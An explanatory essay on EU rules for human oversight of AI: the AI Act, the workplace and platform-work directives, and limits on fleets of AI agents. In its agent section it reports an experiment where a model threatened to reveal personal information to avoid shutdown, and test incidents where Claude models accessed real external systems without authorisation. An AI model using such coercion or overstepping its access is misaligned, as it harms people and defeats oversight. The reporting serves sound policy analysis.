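*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. On this reading, Article 14 shares a weakness with the 2017 opinion. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, sets a higher standard in its guidance on automated decisions. It counts oversight as meaningful only if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions, and it gives most weight to the moment before an output takes effect, when a person can still prevent the harm. A bank whose overseer checks a sample of refusals each Friday might be able to defend itself under Article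 14, but the overseer would always see those refusals after they had taken effect.

### When oversight is only nominal

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that such policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial systems, because an agency can point to the human overseer and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm. *Humanwashing* (2026), which cites Green's article, gives this kind of complaint a name.

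If a bank's software unfairly refuses applicants from one district, having a human overseer lets the bank reply that a trained person was free to reverse every refusal, instead of having to defend the software. The applicants are no better off, and the overseer may take the blame.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats oversight as one layer in a larger system of risk management, because people cannot address every risk. It calls oversight effective only if it makes harm rarer or less severe, including harm that people cause by intervening, as when an officer overrides a sound decision out of prejudice. Article 14 similarly intends oversight especially for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. On this view, a bank misunderstands the law if it uses an overseer to excuse a bad model.

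Some known practices can also make oversight less nominal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the software's answer, that they give written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that managers leave them enough time to think. Auditors can then check a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed for rubber-stamping. These steps take time, which is usually what an organisation hoped to save, so a bank's willingness to spend it is quite a good test of whether its oversight is sincere.

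These replies deal well with the claim that people cannot oversee AI. They deal less well with legitimation, because good oversight makes a questionable system look even more acceptable. Green proposed making the institution, rather than the individual overseer, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get approval after public review. Whether to use the system would again be the first decision. Article 27 requires some of the justification, but not evidence that oversight works or public approval.

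Enforcement is also difficult. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a regulator can verify the ability to override no better than a client can. An inspector can check that an override button exists and that the overseer has a certificate, but can less easily tell whether she would press the button. This argument is somewhat too pessimistic, because a bank could slip files with known errors into the queue and count how many she catches. Customers may find proof even harder. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased problems of evidence in court.

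### Where the rules stood in December 2026

As of December 2026, nobody yet had to comply with Article 14, 26 or 27. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. The legislators did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities.

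| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions in Article 5 | February 2025 |
| Ninth prohibition | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Some systems will remain exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant rules apply, further units of the same model can be sold and used without additional obligations until its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy established lending software in 2028 without having to provide the human overseer described in Article 14. The provision spares companies from rebuilding products that already work, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products.

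The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it weakened the AI literacy duty that already applied to all providers and deployers. They previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stricter requirement for competent overseers in Article 26 remains. The legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, so the Commission must write the corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

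The Commission has issued guidance piecemeal. In May 2026 it published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which help companies determine whether the duties apply to them. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that more guidelines on compliance were to follow. In November the Commission released a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment, open for comment until 15 January 2027, and invited deployers to test it on one of their own systems.

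The technical detail of oversight will depend largely on a European standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, is finished and the rest are still in development.

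To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI standard could skip its final formal vote if the preceding public enquiry went well. They described this as exceptional and temporary in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), and explained that comments from the enquiry would go into the next version. An objection to how a standard treats oversight might therefore have no effect until companies were already using the standard. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

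The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out in Germany on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, which supports Baum and Laux's reading, although the draft has a separate chapter on reviewing biometric matches. Other headings cover testing for automation bias, overloaded overseers, and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. If the tests are demanding, they could address part of the complaint that oversight is only nominal.

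According to DIN, the draft is aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Its section on what overseers must be able to do has headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. These are the powers in points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), except that deciding not to use the system has no heading of its own.

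## 2019 to 2026: workers' say over AI at work

Article 26 of the AI Act regulates how an employer uses a high-risk system it has already chosen. In its 2017 opinion, the Committee also wanted governments, employers and unions to decide together how workplaces use AI. The Committee and the unions pursued this mainly through labour policy. By December 2026 they had obtained a voluntary agreement with employers and an EU law for people who work through apps such as Uber. Neither lets workers reject a system. Proposals to extend the law to ordinary workplaces have split the Committee.

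### The emergency brake

After the expert group finished its guidelines, the Commission published its own plans for "human-centric" AI and asked the Committee for an opinion. Franca Salis-Madinier was the rapporteur, and members adopted her text (INT/887) on 30 October 2019 by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. The EESC's *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019) said that employers must inform and consult workers and their representatives when introducing AI likely to change how they organise, supervise, evaluate or recruit staff. People were to remain free to decide differently from the system. Workers also needed training in how to stop machines in an emergency, which the Committee called the "emergency brake principle".

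This was a narrow advance on the 2017 opinion, which had given workers no stated power to stop a machine. The Committee was discussing health and safety, alongside an international standard for robots that work beside people, and it asked for training rather than a legal right to stop the machine. Such training could teach a warehouse worker which button halts a robot that is about to hit a colleague. Software that sets an exhausting pace may injure more people over a year, but no single moment would prompt anyone to press a stop button.

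The Committee asked for less on collective decisions than it had in 2017. An employer who consults staff must hear their objections but still makes the decision. The opinion's main text also refers only to human control and oversight, not to human-in-command.

### What unions and employers signed

European organisations of employers and unions negotiated an agreement on digitalisation from June 2019 to March 2020, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022). The ETUC signed the agreement in June 2020 with three employers' organisations: BusinessEurope, SMEunited for small firms and CEEP for public services.

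The European Social Partners (2020) state in their agreement that human control over machines and AI "should be guaranteed in the workplace", but they do not define control. They list the "human in control principle" among "measures to be considered", beside risk assessment, fairness and transparency, so an employer could consider these measures and reject them.

The employers agreed to manage a process jointly with workers' representatives, from exploring a technology's effects to monitoring the results, and to give those representatives the information and facilities they need to take part. Where a company uses AI in recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal, the text suggests that an affected worker can ask for a human to intervene or contest the decision. UNI Europa's *European Social Partner Framework Agreement on Digitalisation* also lists among the unions' gains a commitment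 to protect people's employment when digitalisation changes their jobs.

In return, the unions committed workers to supporting their companies' growth and success. They also accepted that any reorganisation of work should respect "employers' prerogatives" as well as workers' interests. These prerogatives usually include choosing equipment and allocating tasks, which limits how much control can pass to the workforce.

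The expert group had defined human-in-command two months before the talks began, but the negotiators wrote "human in control", and there is no evidence of why. The group's pilot questionnaire had asked organisations to name the "human in control", so the phrase may have come from there. "Human in control" covers less than "human in command". The signatories describe their section on AI as dealing with "how and under which circumstances" AI enters the world of work, which leaves out whether it should. Their overall goal is the "successful integration" of digital technologies. A company could go through the whole process in good faith without asking its staff whether they wanted the system.

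The process can still influence a system's design. It allows for a trial before full use and lets the two sides define their roles and check the results together. A union that hears of a purchase early can use these provisions to ask for changes before those changes become expensive.

The signatories gave their national member organisations three years to implement the agreement in whatever way suited each country, such as through a collective agreement or joint guidance. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, notes that yearly joint reports list what each country has done. The European Social Partners' *About the project* describes a website that the employers and unions built with the agreement's text and examples. If national organisations had done or reported nothing after four years, the European signatories would work with them to find a way forward. The agreement sets no penalty,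 and workers can enforce it only where it has been turned into a binding agreement or national law.

### Decisions that only a human may take

The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, obliges member states to legislate on work through digital platforms, mostly delivery and ride-hailing but increasingly also cleaning, care and translation. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). If a platform controls their work, the law presumes that they are its employees unless the company proves otherwise.

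Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance. Qualified staff must monitor those systems, according to CEC European Managers, a confederation of managers' associations. Workers can have significant decisions reviewed by a human and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, as the Commission explained in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.

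That last rule is the closest EU labour law has come to the reserved decisions the Committee wanted. It is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense and turns part of the ILO commission's 2019 demand about "final decisions affecting work" into law. Article 10 of the directive also gives the people overseeing the systems authority to override the systems, and protects those people from dismissal for doing so. The Committee had asked for similar protection in the AI Act but did not get it.

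Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that helps to explain why suspensions should require human approval. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. This suggests that automated suspensions are often wrong, but not that a human would do better, especially one who has to approve many cases quickly. The right to a review therefore matters because it requires someone to look at a case that the worker has disputed.

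The directive's collective rules get less attention. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and must give workers a private channel to communicate and organise. Couriers who never meet may otherwise have no way of discovering that an app update has cut everyone's pay. As with the 2020 agreement, however, consultation does not require the workers' consent.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. About half of the other 24 states were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On 3 December, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four states had missed the deadline. The fourth was evidently Lithuania, since Haász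 (2026) tags it alongside the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

The EU's Court of Justice can fine states for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for passing a whistleblower law late. Until a state acts, its platform workers have to rely mostly on older law, which can still lead to large fines. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, although the Netherlands had not yet transposed the directive. But a regulator's fine comes after drivers have lost their income, and it does not give their representatives a say in the next version of the software.

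### Towards a law for every workplace

Most workers managed by algorithms work outside platforms. According to CEC European Managers, Eurofound's 2024 survey of working conditions found that algorithms allocate tasks to 16 per cent of workers and monitor the performance of 18 per cent. The EESC addressed these workers' situation on 22 January 2025 in its opinion *Pro-worker AI*, again with Salis-Madinier as rapporteur. *Pro-worker AI* calls for a dedicated EU legal instrument that would enforce social dialogue (negotiation and consultation between employers and unions) when employers deploy AI. The instrument would extend the platform rules on algorithms to all workers. It would also give workers' representatives companies' data protection assessments, as the platform directive does.

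The vote was 142 to 103, with 14 abstentions. Earlier opinions on human control had passed with no more than three votes against, so the principle itself had met little opposition. Members divided when the majority attached it to a new labour law.

The day after that vote, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for jobs and social rights, told the Committee she would push for legislation on AI at work, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work*. Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party, then led the European Parliament's work on a request for such a law. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reported in July 2025 that every political group on the employment committee supported a draft framework. The groups wanted human supervision of sensitive decisions, including promotions and redundancies, and a ban on emotional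 surveillance. Supervision is a weaker requirement than the platform rule on dismissals, because it lets software make the decision while a manager supervises.

CESI, a confederation of independent unions, confirms that Parliament adopted the report in December 2025. The Commission answered on 10 March 2026 without committing to legislation on AI at work. A parliamentary source quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) called the answer "real doublespeak". National governments had also disagreed that month about whether they needed a new initiative, according to Agence Europe's *Quality jobs*.

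The Committee adopted another opinion in March 2026, at the request of Cyprus, which held the Council presidency. EESC (2026) quotes its rapporteur, Nicoletta Merlo, on the need for "worker involvement to address risks like reduced autonomy". In EESC's *Enhancing quality in employment and working conditions*, the Committee supports Parliament's request and sees an opportunity to extend the principles of the platform rules to all workers. But it wants the Commission to assess existing law thoroughly first and to avoid overlapping instruments. These conditions address part of the employers' criticism from the year before. In its key points, the Committee invokes the "human-in-control principle", using the wording of the 2020 agreement.

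The Commission will probably legislate through a planned Quality Jobs Act. The ETUC had called for binding rules on algorithmic management in its reply to the first consultation (ETUC, 2026), and a second consultation opened in July. *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (money.ro, 2026) described AI and algorithms in staff management as one of the main chapters of the planned law. The Commission had still made no proposal at the end of November. Mînzatu hoped it would adopt one in early December, according to *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026).

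### The employers' case

The fullest statement of the employers' objections is the counter-opinion that members of the Committee's Employers' Group put forward in January 2025. It lost by 112 votes to 136, but the Committee had to append it to the opinion because it won more than a quarter of the votes. The EESC's *Record of the Proceedings* (2025) contains the text and a summary of the debate.

Their main argument was that the EU already had enough law. Isabel Yglesias, who presented the counter-opinion, cited 116 legal instruments. That number covers the EU's entire digital agenda, and the counter-opinion lists only six laws that protect workers when an employer deploys AI. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that these six leave gaps. The platform directive applies only to platforms, and the AI Act only to software that meets its definition of AI. Data protection law covers almost any system that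 processes workers' data, but a company can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets.

*The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) bases its claim on an OECD survey in which most of the tools companies use to manage staff were not AI. The survey also supports the employers' side, as it found that 67 per cent of US firms use software to sanction workers, against 4 per cent in Europe. If European law explains even part of that difference, the existing rules are working better than their critics claim.

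The employers also wanted the EU to enforce its current rules before writing new ones. This request was sensible in January 2025 but is much harder to defend now, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems at work will not apply until December 2027.

Mira-Maria Danisman complained in the debate that there was little data on how much European workplaces, particularly smaller ones, used AI. An EU survey from October 2026, cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, has since found that 42 per cent of the small and medium-sized companies questioned used AI or algorithmic management. Of the uses they named, performance monitoring came up in 36 per cent of cases. These figures show that the practice is common, but they don't measure how often it harms anyone.

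The employers' best objection was that lawmakers had designed the platform rules for a particular kind of business, and that treating them all as digital platforms would discourage companies from adopting new technology. A bakery that uses a simple program to plan its weekend staffing hardly needs the procedures of a company that manages thousands of couriers by app. But this is an argument about which rules to extend, and a baker has as much reason as a courier to want a human to make the decision if software recommends dismissing her.

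Sophia Reisecker, who spoke against the counter-opinion, replied that a lack of investment, not regulation, was holding innovation back. She also said the employers praised social dialogue without giving practical examples of it. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the gains in productivity. Three firms are too few to be conclusive, but the result is some evidence that consultation need not slow a company down.

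The employers used the Committee's phrase, "human in command", and attributed it to the 2020 agreement, which says "human in control". Neither phrase specifies whether the humans are managers or workers.

### A warehouse automates its shifts

Suppose a logistics company in the EU employs 300 people in a warehouse and plans to buy software that assigns their shifts. The software forecasts the number of parcels and ranks staff by speed and attendance. Supervisors currently draw up the schedule and let people swap shifts. The table shows what the staff would get under each instrument.

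| Instrument | What the company must do | What the staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 directive on information and consultation | Inform and consult them on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially | Object and suggest changes |
| 1989 directive on safety at work | Assess risks to health and safety | Point out risks, such as too little rest between shifts |
| AI Act, if the system is high-risk | From December 2027, inform them and assign a competent overseer | Find out about the system; no power to refuse it |
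| 2020 framework agreement | Only what national law or a collective agreement has made binding | Propose a trial and joint monitoring |
| Platform Work Directive | Nothing, because they do not work through a platform | Nothing |
| Collective agreement on the software | Whatever it has signed | Refuse, limit or end its use, if the agreement allows |

Timing matters most in the first row. Staff consulted while the company is comparing products can ask for one that preserves swaps or ignores speed, but by a week before installation the company has probably signed the contract. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers who hear of a system that late have no real influence, and want collective bargaining to cover the introduction and design of such systems.

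The AI Act may not help. It treats certain AI systems that assign tasks or monitor workers as high-risk, and this software might qualify because it ranks people. If the supplier replaced the ranking with a fixed rotation, the program might not count as AI, even though it could still give a single parent four night shifts in a row. industriAll Europe notes that where the Act applies, employers must inform workers and their unions about a high-risk system, but that it mentions consultation only in a recital.

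Suppose the software is running and a packer gets fewer shifts after two weeks off sick. Other law may protect her. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers by cutting their access to shifts when they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The packer could cite that reasoning, but she would first have to find out that the software had counted her absence. A courier in a country that has transposed the platform directive could ask how the system assessed him and have a human review a significant decision. The packer would instead have to piece together similar rights from data protection law, and might need to show that losing a few shifts affected her significantly.

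A company can say that a human is in control if a supervisor has to approve each week's schedule, even if the supervisor has only ten minutes to review 300 people's shifts. The emergency brake stops conveyor belts and robots, but nobody can use it to stop a schedule.

A collective agreement could give the staff all three powers. It could cover use by allowing the software only after a three-month trial and a joint decision to continue. It could set limits by excluding sickness data and requiring notice of any change to the ranking. It could cover overriding by letting workers keep the right to swap shifts and letting either side suspend the system if complaints passed an agreed number. The staff would need a union or works council strong enough to obtain these terms, but no new technology.

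National law can provide some of that strength. The AI Act lets member states give workers better protection than it does. In Germany, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement on how it distributes working hours, and a conciliation board decides if they cannot agree. The council could therefore delay this software until the company had negotiated. In a warehouse with no union or works council, staff would depend on what the Quality Jobs Act eventually contains. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to include independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems, which would help the packer after she lost her shifts. She and her colleagues would still need someone to bargain for them to influence the purchase of the software.

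## 2025 to 2026: deciding to use agents and setting their limits

A collective agreement can set limits on scheduling software partly because everyone knows what the software does. People know less about what agents will do, because agents work out for themselves how to reach a goal such as settling customers' complaints. Nobody can approve every step that forty agents take, so much depends on what people can decide before the agents start.

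The powers to decide on use and to set limits seem the two most likely to survive. A company can decide once whether to use a fleet of agents and set limits once for all of them. This takes little longer for forty agents than for one, and nobody has to work at the agents' speed. Baum and Laux expected boundaries set in advance to work better than live supervision of fast systems. Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, written by a threat-management director in aerospace and defence, makes a similar argument about agents, recommending that people audit the rules an agent works under instead of its individual transactions.

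In the same article, agents gain autonomy in stages. Staff first register every agent, then approve each of its recommendations, then let it act within closed-off workflows, and only later let it work independently. Managers have to decide on use at each stage rather than just once, and they should decide again whenever an agent gets a new tool or task, but this still means only a handful of decisions.

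### Goals and means

The main objection is that an agent given a goal chooses its own means, so whoever sets its limits has to anticipate actions that nobody has listed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates this with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money. A later version, with a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A manager could have prevented the loss on the cubes by setting a minimum price, but few would have thought to prohibit ordering live fish.

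Newer models will presumably make fewer foolish purchases, but a more capable agent can find more ways to reach a goal, including bad ones. In another Anthropic experiment, set in a simulated company, when a model with a broad goal learned that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Gardhouse and colleagues regard this as a failure to respect limits on how to pursue a goal, not a lack of intelligence.

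One reply is that a company can list what an agent may do and block everything else, instead of listing forbidden actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant that needs to read messages but doesn't need to send or delete them. If the mail system gives the assistant read access only, it cannot send anything, whatever plan it makes.

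Permissions offer less protection when a permitted action can itself do harm. Security Management describes an agent that acts as a logistics coordinator and is allowed to move parts between warehouses. An attacker who manipulates the agent can use that permission to send sensitive parts to an unmonitored loading dock. The article recommends making the agent's authority depend on the task and asking a supervisor to confirm when the timing or data look unusual. This is sensible, but it brings back human approval of individual actions where limits set in advance are not enough.

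### Forty refund agents

Suppose an online shop runs 40 agents that handle refunds. Each agent may make up to 30 refunds an hour of no more than €200 each, so it can pay out at most €6,000 an hour. A manager might well accept that, but together the 40 agents can pay out €240,000 an hour without any of them exceeding its limits.

This could happen without any malfunction. If a customer found a story about a lost parcel that the agents reliably accepted, and posted it online, 1,200 people could each collect €200 within an hour. Agents that run on the same model are likely to accept the same story, so the shop's forty agents do not make independent judgements.

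The shop therefore adds three limits.

| Limit | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent: 30 refunds an hour, up to €200 each | Holds one agent to €6,000 an hour | The fleet can pay out €240,000 an hour |
| Fleet-wide cap of €20,000 an hour | Cuts the hourly maximum to a twelfth | Who gets the money; losses over many hours |
| List of excluded cases | Sends certain claims to staff | Cases that nobody thought to list |
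| Ban on creating further agents | Keeps the fleet at 40 | Mistakes by those 40 |

The hourly cap of €20,000 does the most to limit losses. At full speed the fleet would reach it in five minutes, and honest customers would then have to wait too, so the manager must also decide what happens at that point. The cap would still allow the fleet to pay out €240,000 over a twelve-hour night, so the shop probably needs a daily cap as well.

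The excluded cases are orders that have already had a refund, accounts whose bank details changed in the past day, and complaints that mention an injury. The first exclusion stops an agent from getting around the €200 limit by refunding a €600 television in three payments. The third is there mainly because the shop wants a person to speak to anyone who may have been hurt. This list is the only limit that reserves decisions for people.

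The ban on creating agents matters because some agents can start others to share the work. If each of the 40 agents started one helper with the same allowance, the maximum without a cap would double to €480,000 an hour. A cap would limit the helpers' refunds if the payment system counted every refund, but not if it counted only those made by the 40 registered agents. Helpers might also lack the list of excluded cases.

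All these limits apply to money the shop pays out. If the shop also tells the agents to keep costs down, they could wrongly refuse hundreds of customers an hour without breaching any limit. The shop would notice a missing €240,000 much sooner than customers who had given up. It could protect these customers by, for example, letting only a person refuse claims above €100, but a manager whose job is to save money has little reason to propose that.

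### Intended and actual limits

A written limit may also not exist in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

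The exercises gave each model the goal of retrieving a hidden piece of information from a target machine. In its first report, in July, Anthropic wrote that "no particular method is prescribed" in such exercises. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack. The lack of an internet connection was therefore supposed to largely limit what the models could reach, but nobody had made sure that they were offline.

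Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After further study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of that test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A more capable model mostly carried on even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Stating a limit clearly therefore helps with some models, but a company should not rely on that alone.

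These incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents misbehave. In the tests, the models were told to break into something and ran without the safeguards of the released products, and each run involved a single model, not a fleet. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, though it is judging its own products. It has engaged METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

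The evidence on limits is stronger because it does not depend on what the models believed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the misconfiguration was in an environment run by another company, so the people who wrote the instructions had not built the barrier the instructions described. One incident dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant records. The refund shop could make a similar mistake if its board approved the €20,000 cap and a contractor forgot to switch it on. Someone should test the cap by trying to exceed it before the fleet handles real money.

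### Who can refuse

At least four parties have some claim to command the shop's fleet of refund agents. The board approves the project, the operations manager runs it from day to day, and the provider decides which functions are switched on when the product arrives. The fourth is the deployer, but in the AI Act that term normally means the shop as a whole, so it does not identify who inside the company holds the power.

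Suppose the product lets agents create helper agents by default. The provider sees this as the customer's choice, because the customer can switch it off. The board approved "refund automation" based on a savings forecast that did not mention helpers. The IT department installed the product with its standard settings. The operations manager, whose bonus depends on the savings, assumed that the board had agreed to all of it. She can pause the agents but not cancel the contract. Each of them could have objected, but nobody decided that agents could create other agents.

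Gardhouse and colleagues call this a many-hands problem, in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread so widely that no participant sees all the risks. They add a fifth party, the suppliers of the tools that agents use, such as payment services. The Act does not treat these suppliers as model providers or system providers, and it relies mainly on contracts to make them share information.

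People in the same company may also disagree about what an agent is. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 76 per cent of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. It distinguishes five ways people approach agents (as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert), each with different expectations about supervision and accountability. A board that thinks it has approved a tool will expect somebody to be operating it, while a manager who thinks of the agents as experts may leave them alone.

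The EU has a pattern for dividing such duties, but wrote it for the companies that supply the most powerful models. Under its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, those providers assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the people who hold these responsibilities must get suitable staff, money, information and computing resources, and that the company's management bodies must oversee this.

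The shop could copy this arrangement. A board committee would oversee the agents, the operations manager would own the risk, a risk team would help her and monitor the results, and internal auditors would check that the limits worked. Besides a budget, the board would have to approve a list of what the agents may do, including whether they may create other agents. That would give the decision on use to the people best placed to make it, because the provider does not see how the shop uses the product, and a manager who inherits a signed contract can no longer refuse it.

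### What the AI Act requires of a fleet

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, so the same rules apply. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

Whether an agent is high-risk under the AI Act depends on what it is used for. Nannini and colleagues point out that the same technology is high-risk if it screens job applicants but brings only transparency duties if it summarises meeting notes. They class agents that process refunds as customer service, which becomes high-risk if the agents are part of decisions on credit or insurance. The invented refund fleet is therefore probably not high-risk, even though it could lose the shop €240,000 in an hour, because the high-risk category is meant for dangers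 to health, safety and fundamental rights rather than a business's financial losses.

Some duties still apply. Since August 2026, customers must be able to learn that they are dealing with an AI system, and the AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities also cover agents. Data protection law applies to the customers' details and orders. But for a fleet outside the high-risk category, the Act leaves the shop to decide whether to set a cap, exclude any cases or assign a competent overseer.

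The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a group of agents as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The same applies to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This matters most when agents divide up a sensitive task, for example when one collects job applications, a second summarises them and a third ranks the candidates. An employer therefore cannot avoid the rules by giving each agent a harmless-looking part of the work.

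That principle does not quite fit the refund fleet, where forty agents do the same job for different customers without contributing to a shared decision. They would probably count as copies of one product, but whether they do would make little difference to the shop. The draft groups agents to classify them, not to estimate the total harm they could do.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that tests the safety of agents, interprets the passage on linked actions to mean that all general-purpose models could be high-risk. This seems too broad, because the linked actions must serve a high-risk purpose. The paper is more persuasive about an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, because someone must then be the provider of a high-risk system. It concludes that the provider is the company that supplies the agent.

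The draft guidelines largely support that conclusion if the supplier markets the agent for almost any purpose. The European Commission would treat such a product as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and advertising. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes those uses. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask this question about tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Nannini and colleagues say that a company selling a general agent platform can either restrict how customers may use it, in both the contract and the software, or design for the strictest rules it can foresee.

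If a supplier has properly excluded hiring as a use, responsibility may move to the customer. A deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The refund shop could do this almost by accident if it also had its agents decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. Its decision to use agents covers only the uses it considered, so this new use would need a new decision. After the 2026 amendments, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the original provider must then help with documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system this way. If the provider has specified this, the shop would have a provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

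Even for high-risk fleets, the legal duty to set limits may be weaker than it looks. Article 14 requires providers to design for human oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers need not implement the provider's oversight measures, because the deployers' general duty to follow instructions does not clearly cover complex arrangements. This is debatable, since a provider could write a cap into the instructions as a condition of use. For some agents, the law may not leave the decision on use to the deployer. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A board could use the same inventory to see what it was approving.

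The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The Commission is preparing separate guidance on when a customer becomes a provider.

Hacker and Holweg (2026) go further by proposing a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks in stages according to their risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. In the refund shop, small refunds might be green, larger ones might need approval, and settling an injury claim might be off limits. The statutory list would address the Committee's 2017 question about which decisions AI may not make. It would cover only legal acts, which is narrower than the Committee had in mind but much easier to write into law.

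### "Human-in-command" for fleets

Neither the Commission's answer on agents nor the general part of its draft guidelines uses the phrase human-in-command. An article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC does apply it to fleets of agents, but this is commercial material with no official standing and shows only how some people use the phrase. The article presents human-in-command as the highest tier of governance, suited to fleet management and corporate "Agentic Command Centers". Under this model, people define the mission, set risk thresholds and keep a kill switch for fleets that deviate from what they intended.

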